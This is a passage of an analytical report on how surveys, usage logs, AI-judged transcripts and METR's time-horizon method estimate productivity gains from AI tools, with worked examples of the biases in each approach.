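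To find careless answers, METR gave each response points for signs of poor quality and removed those with more than five. For example, a response got three points if its value and speed answers pointed in opposite directions, but one that contradicted itself by answering "two months" and "twenty copies" would get only two. The filter was lenient, removing only 10 of 359 responses although about two-thirds had at least one flag. The most common flag was for hours that added up to an impossible total across activities. Most of the main results don't depend on how strict the filter is, but the 3× median for speed can change with it.

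### Who answers a survey about AI

METR found its respondents through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's professional networks. About 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. Respondents who used AI more tended to report larger value gains.

A low response rate can distort a survey's result even if every answer is accurate. Suppose METR emails 1,000 people, and AI has made 100 of them five times as productive and the other 900 only 1.2 times as productive. If 12 people from the first group and 8 from the second reply, the response rate is 2% and the median answer is 5×, although the median for all 1,000 people is 1.2×.

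METR doesn't know the size or even the direction of this effect, since people who dislike AI may also be keen to answer. It paid about 70% of participants an average of $200, which probably attracted some who had no strong views. In its second developer trial, the bias was more clearly in the other direction, because METR lost the developers who expected the most from AI. A survey and a trial of the same profession could therefore disagree even if nobody misjudged anything.

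### Seven very high answers

Seven respondents reported gains of 10× or more on at least two of the three value questions. METR read their responses in detail and, where it could, looked at what they had produced.

In two cases the work was public, and METR is confident that both people overstated the change in value. In two others, the descriptions of what AI had done didn't fit METR's sense of what agents can do. One respondent's agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity more than value. The remaining two respondents gave too little information for METR to judge.

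METR didn't clearly confirm any of the seven extreme answers. This has little effect on the medians, because seven answers are only 2% of the sample, but it is a reason against using the highest answers as evidence of what an expert user can achieve. METR picked these cases because they were extreme, so they aren't evidence of whether someone who answered 2× was also exaggerating.

### Why METR's own staff reported less

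METR's employees reported lower value gains than any other group it examined. METR leans weakly toward the explanation that these employees know about the perception gap in its 2025 trial and have corrected their estimates toward the truth. But they might have overcorrected, because a result from early 2025 may no longer apply. Other possible explanations are that their work suits AI less well, or that they have fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value.

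Differences in who chose to respond might also explain part of the gap. METR's staff were far more likely to take part than strangers who got an email, so the staff group probably includes more people with unremarkable experiences. If everyone METR emailed had replied, the other groups' estimates might have been lower.

AI may save METR's staff a fair amount of time despite their low value estimates. In METR's analysis of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions, even the lowest estimated speedup was about 1.5×. Both results could be right if much of that time went into work they would otherwise have skipped.

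METR could test its preferred explanation by telling a random half of new respondents about the 2025 trial before asking for their estimates. If that half gave lower estimates, knowing about the trial would be the cause. METR would still have to measure the work to find out whether the lower estimates were more accurate.

### Anthropic's survey of its staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and published the results that December. They reported an average productivity gain of 50%, up from 20% a year earlier. The question in the *Claude at Work Survey* was "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" Respondents could choose less done than before, no significant change, or one of several bands for getting more done "in the same time", from 0–20% and 20–40% up to "more than 100%".

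The survey offered six options for getting more done and only one for getting less, which may have led respondents to think a gain was the normal answer. Anthropic also had to assign a number to each band to average the answers, and the top band has no upper limit. Since 14% of respondents chose that band, counting their gain as 200% instead of 100% would raise the average by 14 percentage points.

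Anthropic also asked what share of people's work with Claude "wouldn't have happened otherwise", again in bands, and the average was 27%. Examples included interactive dashboards, extra documentation and exploratory experiments. Respondents used Claude in 59% of their work, so about 16% of all their work would not have happened without it. But if they got 50% more done, a third of their output was additional. Some of that third may be work that they or a colleague would have done later. The bands are also wide, and the questionnaire doesn't define a percentage of work as a share of hours or of output.

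The wording doesn't separate speed from value either. An engineer who builds a dashboard nobody needed has still got more done. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys count the time all their current tasks would have taken without AI, including tasks they took on only because AI made them quick.

When Anthropic's engineers adopted Claude Code, the number of merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%, which Anthropic says roughly corroborates the gain reported in the survey. But respondents said they were already 20% more productive a year earlier. If Claude Code arrived in between, the corresponding reported gain is from 1.2 to 1.5 times the baseline, or 25%, much less than 67%. The comparison is also inexact because pull requests can become smaller and the survey included researchers as well as engineers.

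Anthropic sells Claude and the respondents work for Anthropic, so both had an interest in the answer. Respondents also had to give their names, which Anthropic acknowledges may have led them to exaggerate Claude's benefits. It also acknowledges that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. About half of the responses came from posts in internal chat channels. The others came from messages to 207 people on 20 teams, of whom 31% answered. That is far higher than METR's response rate by email, but METR's respondents had less reason to please the organization surveying them.

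For most kinds of task, people reported on average a slight decrease in time spent and a larger increase in output, but some spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. They mentioned having to clean up its code and understand code they hadn't written. One said that Claude helped them persist with tasks they would previously have abandoned, which takes more time but may be worth it.

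### OpenAI's survey of scientists

In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed 251 scientists in an OpenAI program that gives academic researchers free access to ChatGPT. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), the scientists estimated that without AI they would need 1.9 times as long to get as much done equally well, on average across eight research activities.

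This question is more precise than Anthropic's because it fixes both the amount and the quality of the work. It still covers the work scientists do now, including tasks they took on because of AI. The answer is a speedup factor and doesn't measure value.

Estimates varied widely by activity. *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news outlet 智东西, gives speedups for eight activities, from 1.35× for administration to 2.83× for writing research software. An average across activities describes a scientist's whole week only if it weights each activity correctly. Someone who spends one day a week on software and four on administration would have an overall speedup of about 1.6×, whereas the simple average of the two figures is 2.1×.

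It is also unclear how well respondents accounted for time spent checking ChatGPT's work. When asked about difficulties with the program, 45.4% named the time needed to check and correct output, the most common answer. Message records show that scientists sent follow-up messages to clarify, check or revise the answer after about a third of their requests. A scientist who remembers only how quickly the first answer arrived would overstate the speedup.

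All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, which published the result on the same day that it announced an expansion of the program. The participants had applied for the program and then volunteered for a survey about AI, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most scientists. Of these participants, 97.6% expected AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the reported gains, saying that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are even worse at it.

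A survey led by Google researchers found a much smaller speedup. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly 7 hours a week. For someone who works 40 hours, that is a speedup of about 1.2×. At OpenAI's 1.9×, the same week's work would take 76 hours without AI, a saving of 36 hours. The implied savings differ by a factor of five, even though both companies sell AI and both surveys covered scientists. Google's respondents may have used AI less, since only about half used it every day, and the two questions may have prompted people to think about different parts of their work.

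### Reported savings and Danish records

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about AI chatbots to the Danish government's monthly records of what nearly every employee earns and how many hours they work. The surveys covered eleven occupations, including software developers, teachers and accountants. The researchers invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, and 25,000 (about 22%) took part in the later one, at the end of 2024. They chose whom to invite from official registers, so the surveys also reached people who had never used a chatbot.

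Chatbot users reported saving 2.8% of their working time on average, or just over an hour in a 40-hour week, according to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*. But at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained workers to use them, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day.

Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how earnings and hours had changed for chatbot users and for similar workers who didn't use them. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they found no difference on average, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day or reported substantial productivity gains.

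The workers' reported savings may still be real. Someone who finishes a report an hour early and starts the next one works the same hours for the same pay, and 85% of users said they put the saved time into other tasks. Employers may also keep most of the benefit. If a tenth of a 2.8% saving went into higher pay, earnings would rise by about 0.3%, far too little for this study to detect. If workers had taken the entire saving as time off, recorded hours would have fallen by 2.8%, a drop that the study rules out.

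The records can therefore show whether reported savings affect pay or hours, but not whether the savings are real. Testing that would require records of what people produce. Chen and Stratton analyzed work records that come closer to this, covering 300 million events such as code changes and calendar entries. In their data, finished software rose by less than coding productivity, so an engineer who reports a large gain in coding could be right even if the company as a whole produces only slightly more.

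### What agreement among respondents can show

Most respondents in these surveys believe that AI helps them, but they differ greatly about how much.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported gain | Approximate speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard, late 2024 | Chatbot users in 11 Danish occupations | 2.8% of working time saved | 1.03× |
| Codreanu and colleagues, 2026 | Scientists | Nearly 7 hours a week saved | 1.2× in a 40-hour week |
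| Anthropic, August 2025 | Its own engineers and researchers | 50% more done in the same time | 1.5× |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | Scientists in OpenAI's program | Same work would take 1.9 times as long | 1.9× |
| METR, early 2026 | Technical workers, half of them regular Claude Code users | 3× speed | 3× |

The Danish workers were using 2024 chatbots, while many of METR's respondents had agents that could complete whole programming tasks, so some of the variation in the table reflects real differences between the tools. But the surveys also differ in their questions and recruitment methods, so readers can't tell from the table how much AI improved between surveys.

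Agreement among one person's answers is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Someone who believes that AI has doubled the value of their work can answer "two months", "two copies" and "half the value" from that belief alone. The agreement then shows that the person understood the questions, but all three answers are wrong if the belief is wrong. Respondents to METR's survey could also guess that the questions were meant to test consistency and adjust their answers to agree with each other.

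Different groups can also agree on a wrong answer. When METR asked its respondents to look back to March 2025, their median estimate of the value gain was 1.3×. METR notes that this is close to the speedup that developers in its 2025 trial believed they got from AI, though those developers were actually slower with it. The survey covered other people and asked about value, so its respondents may have been right about themselves, but their agreement with the developers is hardly confirmation.

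If people in 2026 overstated their gains by the same factor of about 1.5, the reported 3× speed gain would really be about 2×, and the lowest of the three value medians, 1.4×, would become a slight loss. The size of today's error is unknown, but the speed result would hold up better under a large error than the value result would.

Surveys might be more reliable for trends than for the size of the gain. If people always exaggerate by the same factor, that factor cancels out in comparisons between years. METR's median respondent put the value gain at 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, and predicted 2.5× for March 2027. However, people gave all three figures at once, and someone who believes that AI is improving quickly may remember the earlier gain as smaller than it was. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would replace the memories with answers given at the time. The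 exaggeration might still grow or shrink as people get used to the tools.

### Asking about value and asking managers

METR advises AI companies that want to track how much AI speeds up their research to ask about value instead of speed. This suits the goal, because a company could triple its staff's speed on unimportant tasks and make little extra progress. Asking about value should also reduce the effect of task substitution, which none of the speed questions in these surveys rules out.

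Value is harder to estimate than speed and much harder to check. Researchers can test a claim about speed by timing similar tasks with and without AI, but timing can't show how valuable last month's work was. Answers to METR's own value questions differed noticeably even where they should have matched, and METR acknowledges that value is the more opaque concept. Companies would probably learn more by asking about both speed and value, and by having people name a few recent tasks and say which ones they would have done without AI. Large differences between the speed and value answers would then be easier to explain.

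METR also suggests asking managers or people who study productivity instead of the workers. Managers see the output of several people and may know whether projects finish earlier or the team needs fewer new hires. They also decide how much to spend on AI tools, so they have reason to think about what the tools are worth.

METR hasn't tested whether managers' estimates are more accurate, and there are reasons to doubt it. A manager often learns how long a task took from the person who did it, and so may repeat that person's error. A manager who pushed for the tools will want them to have worked, and at an AI company the tool may be the manager's own product. The outside experts who predicted the result of the 2025 trial were also removed from the work, and they were further off than the developers, though they were predicting an experiment and had no team to observe. Managers' answers would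 be more convincing if they came with evidence such as delivery dates or budgets from before and after the team adopted AI.

METR also asked respondents what they would give up to keep their AI tools, and the median answer was 29% of their salary for one month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had Claude estimate the salaries and partly because employers receive most of the value of their workers' AI use. For a future survey, it suggests taking AI access away from some randomly chosen respondents for a month. People would then have a reason to answer carefully, and METR could compare what those respondents delivered that month with what they had said they could do without AI.

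## Estimates drawn from transcripts and usage logs

Surveys depend on people's memories, but chatbots and coding agents keep a record of every session. Researchers can give those records to an AI model and ask it how long a person would have needed to do the same work.

To calculate a speedup, researchers also need the time the person spent working with AI. Sometimes they infer it from the timestamps of the person's messages, and sometimes they have the model estimate it too.

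### Claude's estimates for 100,000 conversations

In November 2025, Anthropic published an average time saving of 80% for tasks in conversations on Claude.ai, its public chat service. The figure comes from Claude's estimates of how long the tasks would take with and without AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and cost $55 in wages.

Anthropic also calculated time savings for each kind of task in O*NET, a US catalog of what people in different occupations do. Most fell between 50% and 95%. At the extreme, users took 11 minutes to develop curricula that Claude estimated would otherwise take 4.5 hours, a speedup of about 25×. If a teacher then spent another hour correcting the material and adapting it to the class, the speedup would be only 3.8×, but that hour would not appear in the chat.

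Anthropic notes that randomized trials typically found savings of 14% to 56%, or even a slowdown, which is less than it estimated from transcripts. It suggests that the difference may arise because transcripts leave out some of the work, or because the trials used older models.

### The test on software tickets

To test how well Claude estimates how long tasks take, Anthropic used records of open-source projects from JIRA, a program that software teams use to track tasks. The records included both the developers' estimates and the working time they had logged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the length of 1,000 tasks from their titles and descriptions alone, whereas the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took.

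| Estimator | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude, after seeing ten tasks with their recorded times | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Rank correlation measures how well the estimates order the tasks from shortest to longest, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 means the estimates are no help. Claude came close to the developers on this measure despite knowing much less. It did clearly worse on the other correlation, which also reflects how much longer one task is than another. Anthropic's summary that Claude's estimates are "only slightly worse" than the developers' therefore fits the first measure better than the second.

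Neither correlation can show that the estimates are at the right level. Suppose an estimator follows the rule

estimate = *k* · *T*^*b*

where *T* is the true time in hours. For any positive *k* and *b*, both correlations equal exactly 1, because the estimates put the tasks in the right order and their logarithms lie on a straight line. Yet the estimates can be far off. The table uses *k* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, and assumes that AI really makes every task three times as fast.

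| True time without AI | Estimated time without AI | True speedup | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 minutes | 3× | 9× |
| 2 hours 15 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes | 3× | 3× |
| 16 hours | 6 hours | 3× | 1.1× |

Claude's errors followed a similar pattern, though they may not have been as large. It overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones, and it overestimated more often overall. Anthropic concludes that the real tasks may have been slightly shorter than reported and that their lengths probably varied more. If most of the conversations were about small jobs, the 80% saving is probably somewhat too high, even without counting the work outside the chat.

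The JIRA test covered only software tasks, and only the time they take without AI. It can't show whether Claude can accurately estimate how long a lawyer needs for a memo, or whether it correctly estimated how long users spent on their conversations.

In a separate check, Anthropic reworded the question for 1,800 conversations. The answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.93, so they don't depend much on the exact wording. But a model that overestimates how long short tasks take will probably do so with any wording.

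Anthropic also used Claude's estimates to project that current models could raise US labor productivity by 1.8% a year if the whole economy adopted them over ten years. Anthropic took the natural logarithm of each task's speedup, weighted it by the task's share of working time and the occupation's share of US wages, and assumed no gain for tasks missing from its sample. Claude also estimated the shares of working time, for example that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code.

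Using logarithms reduces the effect of errors in the estimates. If Claude overstated every unassisted time by 50%, a reported 5× speedup would really be 3.3×. Its logarithm would fall from 1.61 to 1.20, and the projected gain would shrink by about a quarter. But if people spent so long checking and finishing the work that the real speedup was 1.5×, about three-quarters of the projected gain would disappear.

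### METR's analysis of its own transcripts

A researcher at METR tried the method on coding agents, using 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026. METR measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person had typed a message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was working with several agents at the same time.

Suppose someone types messages at 9:02, 9:07 and 9:31, and the ten-minute windows start on the hour. METR would count two windows, or 20 minutes of work. If the resulting code would have taken two hours to write by hand, the estimated speedup is 6×. But if the person spent the time between messages reading the agent's code, they worked for about half an hour, and the actual speedup is about 4×. The method can also underestimate the speedup, because a message that takes ten seconds to type can count as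 ten minutes of work.

To estimate the time without AI, METR first had OpenAI's GPT-4o shorten the transcripts by summarizing what the agent did, while keeping the changes to the code. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer with full context would need to produce the "net successful output". The estimate excluded work that the user rejected or abandoned, as well as setting up the agents, explaining code from the same session and fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced. When the agent wrote a long design document, GPT-5 was supposed to count only the time needed to arrive at the design.

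These rules avoid a problem with Edison Scientific's tally for Kosmos, which counted every paper and analysis whether or not a person would have needed it. Without the rules, an agent that broke something and then repaired it would seem to have done more work than one that got it right the first time.

### How METR checked the judge

METR compared GPT-5's time estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated how long the work in 26 of their own transcripts would have taken unassisted, and one estimated eight more from only the resulting code changes and issues. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, but were occasionally further off.

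The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83, well above Claude's 0.46 on the JIRA tasks. But Anthropic compared Claude's estimates with recorded working time, while METR compared GPT-5's with the staff's estimates. If the staff misjudged how long their work would have taken by hand, GPT-5's estimates could match theirs and still be wrong. GPT-5 could also see the code, whereas Claude saw only a short description of each task.

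METR also compared the estimates with the amount of code that one staff member committed (saved to a project's shared record). The number of lines committed per day explained about 46% of the variation in that person's estimated task time. This suggests that the estimates partly track how much work got done, but like the other correlations, it can't show whether they are too high by a constant factor.

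GPT-5's estimate was higher than the person's in most of the 34 cases, so averaging over thousands of sessions probably wouldn't cancel its errors. METR considers the method accurate enough to distinguish between no speedup, a 10x speedup and a 100x speedup, but not to measure each person's exact speedup.

### Why the result is a soft upper bound

The researcher calls the resulting speedups of about 1.5× to 13× a soft upper bound on how much more productive AI made each person, partly because the judge probably gave the agents too much credit.

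The judge tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also scored each transcript separately, so it couldn't detect when a new session was a second attempt at the same job. Suppose an agent fails to build a feature that would take four hours by hand, and the user closes the session without complaining. The next day, another agent succeeds. The judge may credit the two sessions with eight hours of work, although the feature would have taken only four.

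The staff also knew their own work better than the hypothetical experienced engineer in the judge's estimates would. For a few days, METR asked several of them how many times faster Claude Code had made the tasks they used it for. Every answer was below the central estimate from the transcripts, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. If they overestimated AI's help, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did, the true speedup was even lower. But they knew about that trial and may have overcorrected.

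That confidence interval reflects only how much each person's speedup varied from day to day. If the judge overestimated the unassisted time by 50% on every transcript, the interval would not widen, but the lowest estimated speedup, 1.5×, would correspond to no actual speedup.

Even an accurate speedup would overstate the gain in value because of task substitution, in which people use AI to do work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Such work made up about 47% of the estimated unassisted time for the staff member who judged the eight sets of code changes. If that work was worth nothing, a 4× speedup would give only about 2.1 times as much useful work per hour.

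The transcripts also exclude the rest of the working day, when AI may help less. The researcher calls the bound soft because the excluded work could also raise the overall figure, as it would for someone who saved even more time with a chatbot on non-coding work than in their Claude Code sessions. The researcher thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

Transcripts can capture gains from running several agents at once, which METR's 2025 trial may have missed because developers completed its tasks one at a time. METR suggests applying the transcript method during a randomized trial to see whether it gives the same speedup. That would test whether the estimates are too high or too low, which none of the checks so far has done.

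### How OpenAI counts successful tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents from January to July. OpenAI rated the difficulty of each task by estimating how long a person would take, and grouped the tasks by that estimate. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts sessions into categories, judged whether each task had succeeded. Success rates generally rose across the groups.

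OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Excluding uncertain outcomes is reasonable, but the success rate then describes only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Those may be easier than the rest, since it is simpler to tell whether a program runs than whether a research idea was good.

If agents succeed at 46% of the tasks with a known outcome, and the outcome is uncertain for a fifth of all tasks, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. METR's judge tended to count a session that ended without complaint as a success, so a success rate based on its judgments could be higher than OpenAI's even if the agents performed equally well.

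Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks rated at four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) described these as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but the hours are OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would take. An agent might take much less time or much more.

In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can fit that description and still need regular corrections. If it does, it replaces less human time than the rating suggests, because a person did some of the work.

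### The rise from 23% to 46%

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) followed in November. Its main success rates count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
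| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so the new figures are not a continuation of the September series. The treatment of uncertain outcomes may also have changed, which could shift the success rates by several percentage points.

The hour bands also look more exact than they are. If OpenAI's ratings have the same weakness as Claude's estimates for the JIRA tasks, the band from two to four hours includes some tasks that would take one hour and some that would take ten. Agents might complete most of the short ones and almost none of the long ones. The 46% would then be a poor guide to how they do on a task that actually takes three hours.

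An unaided success rate doesn't translate directly into time saved either. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks that would each take three hours by hand, and spend 45 minutes per task writing instructions and checking the result. If 46 succeed and the researchers redo the other 54 by hand, they spend 75 + 162 = 237 hours instead of 300, a speedup of about 1.3×. At March's rate of 23%, the same calculation gives 306 hours, so delegation would have slightly slowed them down. In practice, they could often fix a failed attempt with a short correction, which would save more time.

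### Usage counts and shares of work

Other figures from OpenAI's logs rose much faster than the success rates. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents' total running time rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. But OpenAI cautions that switching to more expensive models can raise this figure even if people do no more with them.

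*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum comment on the November report, points out that lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. If experiments measure research better than lines of code do, the agents' extra activity may have produced much less extra research than the rise in code suggests. But experiments also require computing power, so their number could level off even if researchers prepared them much faster.

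OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the remaining 60% with agents would get as much done as the full team without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The answer is hypothetical and comes from OpenAI's own staff, but the gain it implies is far smaller than the growth in agent use.

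Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of how much AI research is done by AI. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. The index draws on logs, weights tasks by human working time, and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

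Errors in the hours can therefore change the share. Suppose Claude leads tasks rated at 26 hours out of every 100, but those tasks would really take 13 hours. If the ratings for the other 74 hours are right, Claude's share is 13 out of 87, or 15%. If all the ratings are double the true hours, the share stays at 26%. An error that scales all the ratings equally would change a speedup but not the index. The index is distorted if the ratings are less accurate for AI-led work than for other work.

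### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% may not be due only to better agents. Success also varies by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models.

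If these two rates stayed the same, researchers delegated nothing else, and monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57%. This 21-point rise would be almost as large as the reported increase, without any improvement in the agents.

The September report suggests the mix did change roughly this way. Between January and August, the amount of text agents generated rose for every kind of research work, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring. Amounts of text aren't counts of tasks, though, and the report doesn't show how the mix changed among tasks rated at two to four hours.

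Researchers may also have learned which tasks suit agents and how to describe those tasks. An agent that would have failed a task can succeed unaided if the researcher writes a better prompt or splits off the part it would get wrong. These skills help researchers, but they could raise the success rate even if the model hadn't changed.

Changes in what people delegate could also hide improvement. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who submitted at least one task rated at more than eight human hours rose nearly tenfold in 2026. OpenAI's researchers also began to delegate longer and more open-ended work. Grouping tasks by estimated hours corrects for some of this, but a vague three-hour problem can be much harder than a three-hour task with clear instructions. If researchers gave agents a larger share of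 vague problems, the agents improved more than the success rate shows.

An agent's success rate could also depend on how many others its user is running, because that affects how closely the user supervises it. By October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. A user with only one agent might correct it at the first odd step, and the task would no longer count as unaided. With four running, the user might miss that step, and the agent might then recover without help or fail completely.

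Better models probably explain part of the increase, since success rose in both bands and OpenAI introduced stronger models during those months. To find out how much, OpenAI could save a sample of tasks that researchers delegated in March, with the code as it stood then, and run October's agents on them with the same instructions. Any error in the estimated hours would then be the same for both sets of agents.

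## Time horizons and tasks rated in human hours

In March 2025, well before OpenAI's reports, METR published a more careful way of rating tasks in human hours. It chose the tasks itself and paid people to do most of them, so most of its human times are measurements. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, originally titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

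The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not need to run for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From human times to a horizon

The 2025 paper uses 170 tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. HCAST, a collection of software tasks that METR built earlier, supplies 97 tasks of between one minute and 30 hours. Seven machine learning research tasks have a fixed rating of eight hours. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fits a logistic curve:

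*p* = *σ*(*β* · (log *h* − log *t*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracketed term is zero and *p* is 50%. The fit finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

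Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of five task lengths, with the results in the second column. With base-2 logarithms, the best fit is *h* = 2 hours and *β* ≈ 1, which gives the third column.

| Human time | Successes out of 10 | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 9 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 73% |
| 2 hours | 5 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 27% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 12% |

The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 46 minutes. The curve is flatter for real models. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6.

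A 50% time horizon of two hours can describe a model that is unreliable on every task of that length, or one that always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR says the truth is in between. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the others.

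### Whose time METR measured

METR's baseliners, the people it hired to do the tasks, were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Together they made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

These attempts gave human baselines for 148 of 169 tasks. Researchers estimated the times for the other 21, all from HCAST. Since METR timed people on all of the very short tasks, the estimates make up about a fifth of the tasks that take a minute or more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that guessed times are more common still among the longest tasks. So as models improve, their measured horizons depend increasingly on the kind of judgment that METR set out to avoid.

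Even the measured times leave out many attempts. METR uses the geometric mean of only the successful attempts, and on the HCAST and machine learning tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4.5 hours, and a third gives up after 8. METR would rate the task at 3 hours. Counting the third person as if they had finished at 8 hours would raise this to 4.2, which is still too low because they would have needed more than 8 hours to finish. But if they failed because they lacked a skill the task requires, 3 hours may be a fair figure for a suitable expert.

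*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data to account for failed human attempts. This raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks the models solved turn out to be longer than METR had assumed.

The baseliners' lack of context probably inflates the ratings. They get roughly the same instructions as the AI agents and have usually never seen the code before. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, and says its ratings likely overestimate how long an expert would take.

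Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix a small set of issues from METR's own software. The AI agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a ten-hour horizon in contractor time would be 33 minutes to two hours in maintainer time.

### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

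If every human time is double its true value, every horizon is doubled too. Doubling *t* adds the same amount to every log *t*, so the fitted *h* also doubles. The growth rate stays the same because old and new models' horizons are inflated equally. An error that affects only long tasks does change the growth rate, because only the newer models can do those tasks. The table shows three invented models released seven months apart.

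| | First model | Second model | Third model | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True horizon | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 7 months |
| All human times twice too high | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 7 months |
| Only times above 2 hours twice too high | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours | 4.7 months |

A real fit would make the last row less exact, since each model's curve uses tasks of every length. But something similar seems to have happened when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues for which other researchers had estimated the human time. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on those issues, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time estimates caused the difference. The estimates were for an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code, and they fell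 furthest below contractors' real times on the easiest issues, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

Estimated times for long tasks could also make growth in time horizons look too slow. People tend to underestimate large jobs, and Claude did the same when it estimated how long software tickets would take. If estimated time rises as the true time to the power 0.8, a horizon that doubles every 7 months will appear to double every 8.75 months.

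In METR's main result, the trend seems much more reliable than the levels. Horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the levels changed far more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

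ErnestScribbler could not test what would happen if METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. Stronger people finish sooner, so the long tasks would be rated too short relative to the rest, and the true growth in time horizons would be faster than METR's figure.

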